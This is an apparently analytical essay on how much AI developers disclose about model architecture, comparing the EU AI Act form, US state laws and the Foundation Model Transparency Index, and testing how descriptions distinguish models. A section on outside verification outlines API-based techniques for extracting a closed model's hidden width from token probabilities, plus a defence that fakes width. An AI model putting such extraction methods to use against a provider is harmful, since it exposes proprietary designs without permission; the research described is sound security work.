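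The obvious objection to the single line is that it tells the reader almost nothing. The form's own three-word example would describe GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro equally well, so it falls below McKernon and colleagues' lower limit. The line is harmless to the developer only because it is too general to be useful to the reader. Someone who accepts this might well prefer California's approach, which at least involves less work for everyone.

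Defenders of the European rule can reply that the line is only a starting point. The developer must have the rest of the documentation ready when it puts the model on the market, and the AI Office can request it, then ask for more, then inspect the code. The Office therefore collects sensitive details only about models it has reason to look into. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a developer to keep any description of a model's design, so a state official who wanted to examine the design would have no required documentation to ask for.

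The reply is fairly convincing for models with systemic risk, because the detailed description already exists and the AI Office only has to request it. It is less convincing for smaller models, whose developers may have written only the 20 and 100 words. Officials also need a reason to ask. The figures for parameters, data and computing can show that a model is a mixture of experts, but not that it uses a new kind of attention, and a developer that wrote "a transformer architecture" wouldn't have hinted at it either.

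The reply is very weak for downstream providers, because they can't demand source code and can request further information only if they need it to build their product or comply with the Act. Most may not mind. A company that rents a model over the internet mainly needs to know what the model accepts, how much of it and at what quality, and the form covers the first two. A company that runs the model on its own machines gets a separate description of the hardware and software it needs. But a company that wants to judge whether a new version is a minor update or a different design can rely only on the 20 words.

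## The case for a detailed public description

If developers published their models' configurations, a company could look up whether a new version has a different design. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard of how much AI companies tell the public, gives credit to developers who publish them. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model".) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argue that designs have moved away from the plain transformer and that outsiders now need more than a general description.

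### Why a family name tells outsiders less than it did

Wan and colleagues make this argument in a single sentence, but the companies' own answers illustrate it well. The *IBM Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published with the Index, contains IBM's descriptions of two generations of its Granite models. Granite 3 is a "decoder-only dense transformer", meaning an ordinary transformer that has no experts and writes text one token at a time. Granite 4 is a "fine-grained hybrid mamba2-dense mixture-of-experts" model. Mamba-2 is a kind of state-space layer, so Granite 4 belongs partly to two architecture families and also has experts. A hybrid like this needs less memory for long texts than a transformer does, but how much less depends on how many of its layers have attention, which the name of an architecture family doesn't specify.

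Naming a model's features can also give too little detail. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick are both mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 16 experts and 109 billion total parameters, while Maverick has 128 experts and 400 billion. A customer who runs Maverick on its own machines therefore needs almost four times as much memory for the weights as it would for Scout. This is a good reason to publish both parameter counts, but a weaker reason to publish the whole configuration, because the customer can plan its hardware without knowing the width or the number of attention heads.

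Outside researchers have more use for the rest of the description. For example, a memory study could work out the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3's weight matrices because DeepSeek had published the configuration, but nobody outside Google can do the same for Gemini.

The wider argument is about accountability. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), written by four of the Index's authors, calls sharing information held inside AI companies "an essential public good" that helps outsiders oversee the companies and limit harm. It describes four subjects as opaque across the whole industry and ripe for new policy: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Architecture is not one of them, so although the Index supports publishing a detailed design as good practice, its authors have not made it a priority for legislation.

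One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the transparency chapter of the European Code of Practice, whose form recommends 20 words on architecture and does not make them public. Wan and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, so the Code could only encourage companies to consider publishing what they write.

### The two questions about design

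The Index has 100 indicators, each a question worth one point. Four concern the model itself, including two about its design.

A company earns the point for the basic model properties indicator only if it discloses the types of data the model takes in, the types it produces, its size, its components and its architecture. The size needs only one significant figure, and the scorers accept "any clear, though potentially incomplete, description" of the architecture. The sample answer that companies received describes a model with 70 billion parameters that takes in and produces text. Its architecture is an "autoregressive (causal, decoder only) transformer language model with rotary position embeddings", which mark each token's place in the text.

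This is an easy standard for architecture, and the 20-word answer for V3 on the European form would probably meet it. The question about components is more confusing because the instructions define components as distinct parts of the model, such as a separate module that retrieves documents, but the sample answer lists stages of training. IBM's answer does too. A law that copied the wording would collect information about training methods under the heading of design.

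The indicator for deeper model properties is much more demanding. The company must describe the architecture in "enough detail to allow for an external entity to fully implement the model". Public code or a configuration file for a public training library is sufficient. The sample answer is just one sentence giving the location of such a file. IBM earned the point by linking to its configuration files in Hugging Face's software.

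The deeper indicator requires the fourth of the five levels, the full configuration. McKernon and colleagues want developers to withhold "precise configurations" even from a confidential government registry, so the two proposals differ on how much detail developers should disclose and to whom.

### How the companies scored

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven wrote their own reports. The team researched the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers separately scored every answer and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

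The average final score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four points for information about the model.

Five companies earned the deeper indicator. The published scores imply that they were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, the same five whose flagship weights anyone could download. Their configurations were already public, so they disclosed nothing extra to earn the point, and the indicator is much less informative than it seems. None of the eight companies with closed models published a full design, though one of them, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, appears to have earned the basic point. A company can therefore disclose its model's size and general architecture while keeping the weights private.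 But the Index has no example of a company publishing a closed model's configuration, as OpenAI and Google would have to do under a law requiring it.

IBM's score is also weak evidence of how much other developers would lose under such a law. IBM estimates that training its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model took 5.66 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth as many as V3, and that the model cost $10 million in total. A developer that has spent far more on a design has more to lose by publishing it. Wan and colleagues find that, at least on training compute, companies are most secretive about the models that probably used the most.

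Publishing a design does not make a company open in general, either. DeepSeek scored only 32 when the team assessed its R1 model, which has the same architecture as V3. The OSAI Index, a separate survey of openness, finds almost no documentation of R1's training data.

### What a zero can mean

The basic indicator is all or nothing, so companies that disclosed quite different amounts received the same score. The table compares three companies that scored zero with two that earned the point. It is based on the scorers' notes in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*, and in the reports on Meta and IBM.

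| Company and model | Data types | Components | Size | Architecture | Basic point | Deeper point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Limited | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes | No | No | Yes, in general terms | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| IBM, Granite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

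Google named a "sparse Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) Transformer architecture" and cited six papers on it. It lost the basic point because it did not give the model's size or components, and it lost the deeper point partly because it mentioned "refinements in architectural design" without explaining them. Its description is still more informative than the European form's example of "a transformer architecture". Someone who thinks one general line is enough would pass Google and fail OpenAI and Anthropic.

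Anthropic objected that it provides most of the basic information and that the Index should split the indicator into its parts. This is a fair complaint, because separate scores would show how far each company is from complying with a given rule, which a lawmaker needs to know, and whether companies are more reluctant to disclose size or design.

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 also does not measure how much less the industry discloses, let alone how much less it discloses about architecture. For the 2025 edition the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and left only nine unchanged. They made several stricter, combined the old questions about a model's basic properties into fewer, and scored a different set of companies. Some of the decline is real, since seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some withdrew information they had previously given. OpenAI,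 for example, named its computing supplier in 2024 but not in 2025.

Part of the decline also came from companies changing their flagship models. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 after it replaced an open-weight flagship with a closed one. Such changes affect architecture disclosure because a company that stops releasing its weights no longer needs to publish the model's configuration.

### What developers publish now

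Meta has since made the same change. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta has moved from its open-weight Llama models to a closed one called Muse Spark, and lists the new model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Muse Spark would therefore earn neither of the two design points that Llama 4 earned.

Meta says that it reworked the architecture, the training process and the data, and that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute, so training compute alone is a poor guide to the model's ability. Meta has not said how much of the saving comes from the design, and outsiders cannot work it out. This is probably the best recent example of why a description of the design can matter, and it also shows how easily a company can stop publishing one when disclosure is voluntary.

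Other developers of closed models mostly describe what the models do. In a model report dated October 2, Anthropic (2026) introduces Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "a faster, lower-cost complement to Claude Opus 5.5" that is strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks. This helps a customer choose between the two models, but a specialist learns nothing from it about how their designs differ.

DeepSeek still publishes its designs. Its *Transparency* page lists V4 and its predecessors with technical reports and model cards. The company says it releases the weights and the code for running every model, and that the reports are meant to help the public understand how the models work. Outsiders can therefore compare V3 with V4-Pro setting by setting, while for Muse Spark they have only Meta's statement that the architecture changed.

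### The developers' reasons and the researchers' answer

OpenAI set the precedent for withholding these details in March 2023. It had published the number of layers and the width of GPT-3, but its technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, including the model's size. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

More recently, OpenAI answered the deeper indicator for o3 with only "Not disclosed". Anthropic said that Claude 4's size and architecture are proprietary and that it keeps them secret "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, including the energy used in training and whether any third party has access to the training data. Because the explanation is so broad, it is little evidence of any particular danger in describing a network.

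Google gives a more specific argument for withholding its training compute. It says that exact figures for computing and parameters, together with the architecture and a summary of the data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also says that bad actors could combine the figures to work out more, and that reverse engineering might expose security weaknesses. The point about combinations is sound, as the estimate of GPT-3's width from two other figures showed. It is a reason to be careful about which exact numbers are published together, but Google evidently doesn't think it rules out naming the type of architecture. The security argument is harder to assess because Google does not say what weakness a description would expose.

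Wan and colleagues reply that companies in the same industry choose to disclose very different amounts. If market conditions forced developers to be secretive, IBM could not have scored 95 or Writer 72. The researchers conclude that transparency mainly reflects how much a company cares about it. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want assurances because they take on some of the model's risks.

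This rebuts the claim that openness is commercially impossible, but openness could still be costly. IBM and Writer may disclose more because their customers reward it and their designs are less valuable to rivals. The assurances that Wan and colleagues expect business customers to want are also more about data, risks and safeguards than about architecture. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of transparency, and when it conflicts with other values, are still open questions. The cost of disclosing architecture depends largely on whether a competitor could use the description. A confidential filing would avoid most of that cost, but researchers and customers would not see it.

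Customers might not lose much if a model's architecture were kept private. The Index also asks companies how long their model takes to complete a set task on named hardware, and only IBM and Writer gave an adequate answer. IBM reported that its 8-billion-parameter model, running on a single Nvidia A100 chip, took about 25.6 seconds to generate 128,000 tokens as 1,000 separate passages. A business comparing running costs can use that figure directly, but would need an engineer to estimate it from a configuration file. Researchers still need the architecture, because they cannot tell from a model's speed which part of the design produced it.

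## Can an expert tell models apart from the description, and can anyone check it?

An architecture description is supposed to let an expert distinguish a model from similar ones with different performance or functions. Open-weight models are a good test of this, because anyone can compare a short description with the full design. The table below covers six, released between December 2024 and August 2026. Three are from DeepSeek: V3, V4-Pro and R1, which generates long reasoning before its answer. The other three are from IBM. Two are ordinary transformers with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the model card *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026) lists their settings. The third, Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, is a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with nine Mamba-2 blocks for every transformer block.

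All six take in and produce only text, and none of the networks retrieves outside information, so the table leaves out those two answers.

| Model | In 20 words | Under the registry's other headings | Main settings in the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | A mixture-of-experts transformer with latent attention, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small experts | Mixture-of-experts transformer; latent attention, balancing by bias, extra prediction module; 61 layers, 58 with experts | Width 7,168; router picks 8 of 256 experts |
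| DeepSeek-R1 | Same as V3 | Same as V3 | Same as V3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A mixture-of-experts transformer with two kinds of compressed attention, in which a router sends each token to a few experts | Mixture-of-experts transformer; two new kinds of attention, modified connections between layers; 61 layers, all with experts | Width 7,168; router picks 6 of 384 experts |
| Granite 4.2 3B | A dense transformer with grouped-query attention, in which groups of attention heads share the same record of earlier tokens | Dense transformer; no major departures; 40 layers, all with attention and ordinary feed-forward networks | Width 2,560; 40 attention heads; feed-forward width 8,192 |
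| Granite 4.2 8B | Same as 3B | Same as 3B | Width 4,096; 32 attention heads; feed-forward width 12,800 |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview | A hybrid of Mamba-2 state-space layers and attention layers, with a router that sends each token to a few experts | Hybrid with experts; nine Mamba-2 blocks for each transformer block | 64 experts, plus the sizes of both kinds of layer |

Six models make 15 pairs. The 20-word descriptions and the registry's headings both distinguish the models in 13 of these pairs. Neither distinguishes V3 from R1, or the two Granite 4.2 models from each other. The full configuration distinguishes the two Granite models, but not V3 from R1.

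The 20-word column does this well only because its answers give more detail than the European form's own example, "a transformer architecture". If the companies copied that example, ten pairs would match and only the hybrid would differ. The registry's headings would not allow such an answer.

The layer count would distinguish only some of these models. V3 and V4-Pro have the same number of layers, and so do Granite 3B and 8B. The layer count would pick out the largest Granite 4.2 model, which has 30 billion parameters and 64 layers, but the 20 words would not.

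Granite 3B and 8B perform differently enough for the lower limit to apply. On a test of finding information in very long texts (RULER at 128,000 tokens), the smaller model scores 55.3 and the larger 71.4, although they are about equally good at calling software tools. The registry already asks for the number of parameters, so a drafter does not need the width or the number of heads to tell them apart.

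Two of IBM's other models, by contrast, can be told apart by the architecture field but not by size. The Decoder lists Granite 4.0 Micro, a standard transformer, and H-Micro, a hybrid, both with 3 billion parameters. The difference matters to anyone running the models because IBM says its hybrids need over 70% less memory for long inputs and several simultaneous tasks, according to InfoQ (2025).

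### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

No architecture description, however detailed, can distinguish V3 from R1, because DeepSeek made both from the same base model, the network after training on general text and before any training as an assistant.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which the company made first by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model and rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. During this later training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the network kept the same layers, width and experts.

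R1 itself went through more stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to help produce a larger set of examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company then started again from the base model, trained it on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

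DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek also used an internal R1 model to generate reasoning examples for V3's own later training, so the two models' histories overlap.

The registry's figures for size, data and computing would hardly help tell the models apart either. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the run covered at most about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used to train the base model. That is within the registry's 5% margin for data. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per token, but most answers were probably far below the limit, so the extra computing should also fall within the registry's 10% margin.

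An official could still tell the models apart by their test results or by a description of what they are for. The registry requests both, but the only test results it requests are from tests the developer has run. It is more dependable to ask which base model the developer started from and what kinds of training followed. IBM's card for Granite 4.2 8B already names the base model, Granite-4.1-8B-Base, and lists the later stages.

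That line would matter for IBM as well. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives the same table of settings for the previous generation. Yet on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the 8-billion-parameter version 4.1 model scores 56.0, while its version 4.2 counterpart, which reasons before it answers, scores 74.0. The test conditions may differ somewhat. The only visible difference in design is that 4.1 uses one set of numbers for both reading and writing tokens, while 4.2 uses two. IBM may have split the set before the later training, or one of the documents may be wrong. Anyone can check this in the model files because the models are open.

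### Telling designs apart or telling models apart

"Distinguish" in the lower limit could refer to designs or models. If it means models, DeepSeek could not comply for V3 and R1, which share an architecture, even by filing the entire configuration. An official who kept asking for more architectural detail would collect sensitive information without getting any closer to telling the two apart. It would make more sense to require the architecture field to distinguish designs, and the whole entry, including the base model and later training, to distinguish models.

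The reference to "different performance" fits badly with an architecture field. IBM reports that Granite 4.1 8B, an ordinary transformer, matches or beats Granite 4.0 H-Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Taken literally, the lower limit would not require IBM to distinguish these two models, even though their designs are very different. It would require DeepSeek to distinguish two models with identical designs.

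A field that only separates designs, not individual models, can be worth having when a design is unusual. A regulator that knew only the sizes of Micro and H-Micro would wrongly expect them to need similar memory. Where the design is ordinary, it is fair to object that regulators care about models and that the field is not worth having.

### What outsiders have measured

Comparing descriptions assumes they are true, and McKernon and colleagues expect officials to have trouble checking that. But outsiders have measured some parts of closed models using only the access any paying customer has.

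Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found the exact width of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Three older models had widths of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048, and cost $1 or $2 each to measure. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800 to measure. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. The same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's width and put the cost at under $1,000.

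Both teams relied on the fact that a language model computes scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens from a list of numbers only as long as the model's width, which limits how the scores can vary. To make the measurement, they needed features that let customers see or adjust token probabilities.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to block the technique or make it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's service as letting customers adjust tokens' scores and see the probability of the most likely token. But by 2026 most commercial providers had restricted both features, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

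Ellis and colleagues combined token probabilities with response times to test what a customer can still learn under these restrictions. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and of total size were off by roughly 50%. With errors that large, an official could not be sure whether a model had 40 layers or 61.

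The measurement is also expensive. A good estimate of width typically takes about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 technique needed. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. Ellis and colleagues did not test hybrids or try the timing method on mixture-of-experts models in real services. The results are a warning to developers that restrictions still let information leak, but they don't yet give regulators a usable tool.

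Total size is easier to estimate from what a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asks models up to 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, and larger models have room for more facts. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models. When each model's size was estimated from the other 92, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. For models that refuse many questions, the estimate is only a minimum. The test could expose a developer that reported 100 billion parameters for a model with a trillion, but it is far too imprecise to enforce the registry's 10% margin.

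Width is the only setting that outsiders have measured exactly in closed models, and the registry proposal lets developers withhold it. An official who knew the width could try to check the layer count with the rule of thumb for ordinary transformers, parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width². For Granite 4.2, this works well at 3 and 8 billion parameters, where it gives 38 and 40 layers and the true number is 40. At 30 billion, it gives 149 instead of 64 because that model has much wider feed-forward networks. So even within one family of conventional models, the check could lead an official to suspect an honest developer of lying.

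Developers can also falsify what outsiders measure. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence that adds random numbers to a model's last layer so that the model seems wider than it is. In their demonstration, a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 appears to have a width of 1,024. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that developers allow such measurements, because customers could use them to detect unannounced changes to a model. A regulator could get much the same benefit without exposing the design to competitors by requiring developers to give only officials the fuller access that customers had in 2024.

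### Identifying a model from its answers

Recognising a model is easier than measuring it. To recognise one, researchers look for a pattern called a fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines as a signature that characterises a specific model. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint does not usually require the developer to add anything.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks models for one-word answers to trivial questions in four languages, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and records how often each answer appears. These frequencies differ between models, so they identify a model using one output token per question. *Forty Questions* (2026) also identifies models from one-word answers, using only forty questions. Li cites an earlier method, LLMmap, that was more than 95% accurate across 42 model versions.

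Bruckner found that a flagship service sold under a company's own brand gave answers with the same distribution as those of an open-weight Qwen model. If that company had filed a description of a proprietary design, an official could have compared it with Qwen's public configuration. Li reports an audit in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not match those from Meta's original weights. An entry can therefore accurately describe the model the developer registered but not the one customers are using.

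Fingerprints are most useful when descriptions can't distinguish models. V3 and R1 have identical designs but behave differently, so comparing their answers should easily tell them apart. Li's method may also show how two models are related. Models that share weights or a base model tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, which sets them apart from models trained from scratch. An official could use this method to check a developer's statement about which base model they used.

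A fingerprint shows only that one model resembles another, not how many layers either has, and it requires a known model for comparison. A registry could create its own reference by recording a model's answers on the day of registration and repeating the questions later. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the design, the weights or just the instructions the service gives the model.

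Some fingerprints also fail on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether a service's token count for a question reveals the model's family. The method was perfect on the cases used to develop it. On held-back test cases, it could judge only half, and among those it recognised only half of the true matches. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) finds that identifying a model from its answers is generally less reliable than using its weights, because answers vary between attempts. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to inspect a model but weak grounds for a fine.

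### What each field would need

| Fact in the entry | What ordinary access shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | What the service accepts and produces | The configuration, which also shows types the service has switched off |
| External retrieval | Hints, such as knowledge of recent events | The code of the service |
| Total parameters | A range of about three times either way | A count from the weights |
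| Number of layers | An estimate that may be off by half | The configuration |
| Kinds of layer | Very little so far | The configuration and running code |
| Departures from a standard design | Very little so far | Running code, or training records if the feature is used only in training |
| Base model | A probable match with a known model | A comparison of the weights, with training records |

An inspector could check most of these facts quickly. In IBM's *granite-4.0-h-1b-base*, a public folder of files for a small hybrid model, the configuration is 1.82 kilobytes and the weights are almost 3 gigabytes. An inspector could read the number of layers in a minute. It is harder to confirm that the files belong to the model that customers use. The inspector could run the files and compare the answers with those of the public service, much as researchers already compare fingerprints.

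Cryptography may eventually provide a stronger link between a registered model and its answers. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applies this method to language models, including designs like DeepSeek's. A developer could then prove that an answer came from the registered weights without handing them over. Such proofs usually hide the weights but not the structure of the calculation, so the official would still need to know the architecture.

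Some features leave no trace in the running model. For example, DeepSeek can discard V3's extra prediction module after training, so an official examining the running code could miss it. In an experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a model trained with the module scored 53.7 on HumanEval and one trained without it scored 44.5, although the two were the same size and took the same amount of computation to run. For features like this, the regulator needs training records or a signed statement with a penalty for lying.

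A signed statement is useful only if it is specific enough to be proved false. If a developer swears that its model has 61 layers and that 58 of them have experts, a later inspection or a former employee could show that this is untrue. A description like "a transformer with proprietary improvements" is too vague to disprove. This is a reason to ask for the layer count, even though few models can be told apart by it and outsiders can't measure it well.

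## Would a general description let a competitor copy the model?

Nobody could rebuild a whole model from the description that the registry or the European form asks for. A competitor could still learn a useful idea from it, if the developer has found one that others don't know about. A more specific description is easier to check but may also reveal more to competitors.

### What copying involves

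McKernon and colleagues intend their upper limit to prevent "replication of the model," but they do not define that phrase. A competitor might want an identical model, a different model that is equally good, or just one of the ideas behind it.

| The competitor wants | What it needs besides the architecture | What a general description adds |
|---|---|---|
| An identical model | The weights and running code | Nothing |
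| A model of equal ability | Training data, computing, a training method and experienced engineers | A design to start from |
| One idea from the model | Experiments to find settings that work, and efficient code | The idea, if the description names it |

An identical model has the same weights. Someone who repeated DeepSeek's training of V3 would end up with different weights, because a network's weights start as random numbers. In practice, the only way to get an identical V3 is to get its weight files.

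A competitor doesn't need the same architecture to build a model of equal ability. IBM's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer, for instance, matches its larger hybrid mixture-of-experts model. The competitor does need data, chips, a training method and know-how, which is harder to list. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes what tends to go wrong as training runs grow: the signals that adjust the weights explode or vanish, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to be practical. Engineers learn to prevent these failures mostly from experience.

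Taking a single idea is hardly "replication of the model" in the ordinary sense. But the upper limit also excludes trade secrets that would significantly help competitors, and an unpublished idea could be such a secret.

### Latent attention after DeepSeek published it

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek introduced latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and used it at a much larger scale in V3. One sentence can state the basic idea, which is to compress the record of earlier tokens.

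An engineer who had only that one-sentence description would still have to figure out several details to make latent attention work. According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), the model needs one matrix to compress the record and another to decompress it. DeepSeek also had to include the numbers that mark each token's position, which it handled separately with an additional query and a key that all the attention heads share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds that a late version of V3.1 calculates latent attention one way during training and while reading a prompt, and another way while writing the answer.

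Other developers adopted the published design. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has latent attention, 61 layers and a width of 7,168, just like V3. Moonshot changed some of the other settings, using 384 experts instead of 256 and 64 attention heads instead of 128. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, used the older grouped-query attention in GLM-4.5 that same month and moved to latent attention with GLM-5 in February 2026. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presents a way to convert existing transformers from ordinary to latent attention, so a developer can adopt it without starting from scratch.

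Moonshot saved itself much of the research behind the design, but very little of the training. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate,

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about 90% of what V3 took.

Moonshot also had far more to work from than a general description. DeepSeek had published V3's configuration, code and weights, along with experiments showing which choices helped. Kimi K2 is therefore good evidence that competitors will use a design they can read in full, but it doesn't show that the words "latent attention" would have been enough for Moonshot to copy it. Not every competitor adopted the design, either. IBM's Granite 4.2 models still use grouped-query attention, more than two years after DeepSeek first described latent attention.

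### The reasoning models that followed o1

When OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, it described the model only in general terms. It said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the architecture, the data or the details of the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from customers.

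DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. Alibaba did the same within days, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, slightly above the 79.2% scored by the full version of o1.

So one general fact may have helped competitors a great deal. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that long chains of reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning, are probably the main cause of a recent speed-up in AI progress. But some of these companies were probably already working on similar methods. If so, OpenAI's announcement only confirmed that the approach was worth more money and chips. We can't tell from the dates alone how much they learned from it.

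Some evidence also suggests that knowing the general fact was not enough. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024 and still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The pseudonymous author suspects that Anthropic was late to master the same technique at scale. If so, a leading company with plenty of chips took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of a widely known idea. But METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks that help from AI probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and the two explanations are hard to separate from outside.

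The main advance in o1 was in its training. DeepSeek gave R1 the same network as V3 and needed no information about o1's design. An architecture field limited to the network's design would not have revealed o1's main advance, but one that also covered training, as McKernon and colleagues' broad definition of architecture does, could have. A line on later training could have revealed it too. That line would help an official tell R1 from V3, but it is both useful and sensitive because later training accounts for much of what makes such models different.

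### How much of a model's ability comes from its design

If architecture contributed little to progress, a description of it could not help a competitor much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which improvements made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that developers needed about 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance.

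Researchers took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, such as a better way of marking positions or a better algorithm for adjusting the weights, and measured how much computing each one had saved. If a new method needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach the same performance that took the old one 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is a factor of two. Most of the improvements gained less than that. Their effects also overlapped, so the total gain was a factor of only 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. A competitor that copied several ideas from a rival would therefore probably gain less than the separate gains suggest.

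The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers mattered much more, and its value grew with scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed another factor of 3.7. These are long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and V3 has more than 20,000 times as many.

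By this account, most architectural progress came from one change of family, from the LSTM to the transformer, and most later refinements were minor. An ordinary registry entry would therefore give little away, because every competitor already knows about transformers. But if a developer found an architecture that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the name of its family could be the most valuable line in the entry. Competitors would learn from it that they should stop refining the old architecture, even though they would still have to work out how to build the new one.

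The dependence on scale also affects who benefits from a leaked design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts saves only 10% of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. In that case, a large rival would gain far more than a startup. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this pattern may exist partly because developers, who were training larger and larger models, looked for methods that suit large models.

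Patel and Han compared the effects of design and data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. When training used 10¹⁹ operations, better data made it 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipes include training methods as well as architecture, so architecture alone must account for less than the 3.7-fold gain.

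Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly matters. They think it has helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Training V3 took over 300,000 times as much computing as their largest runs. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

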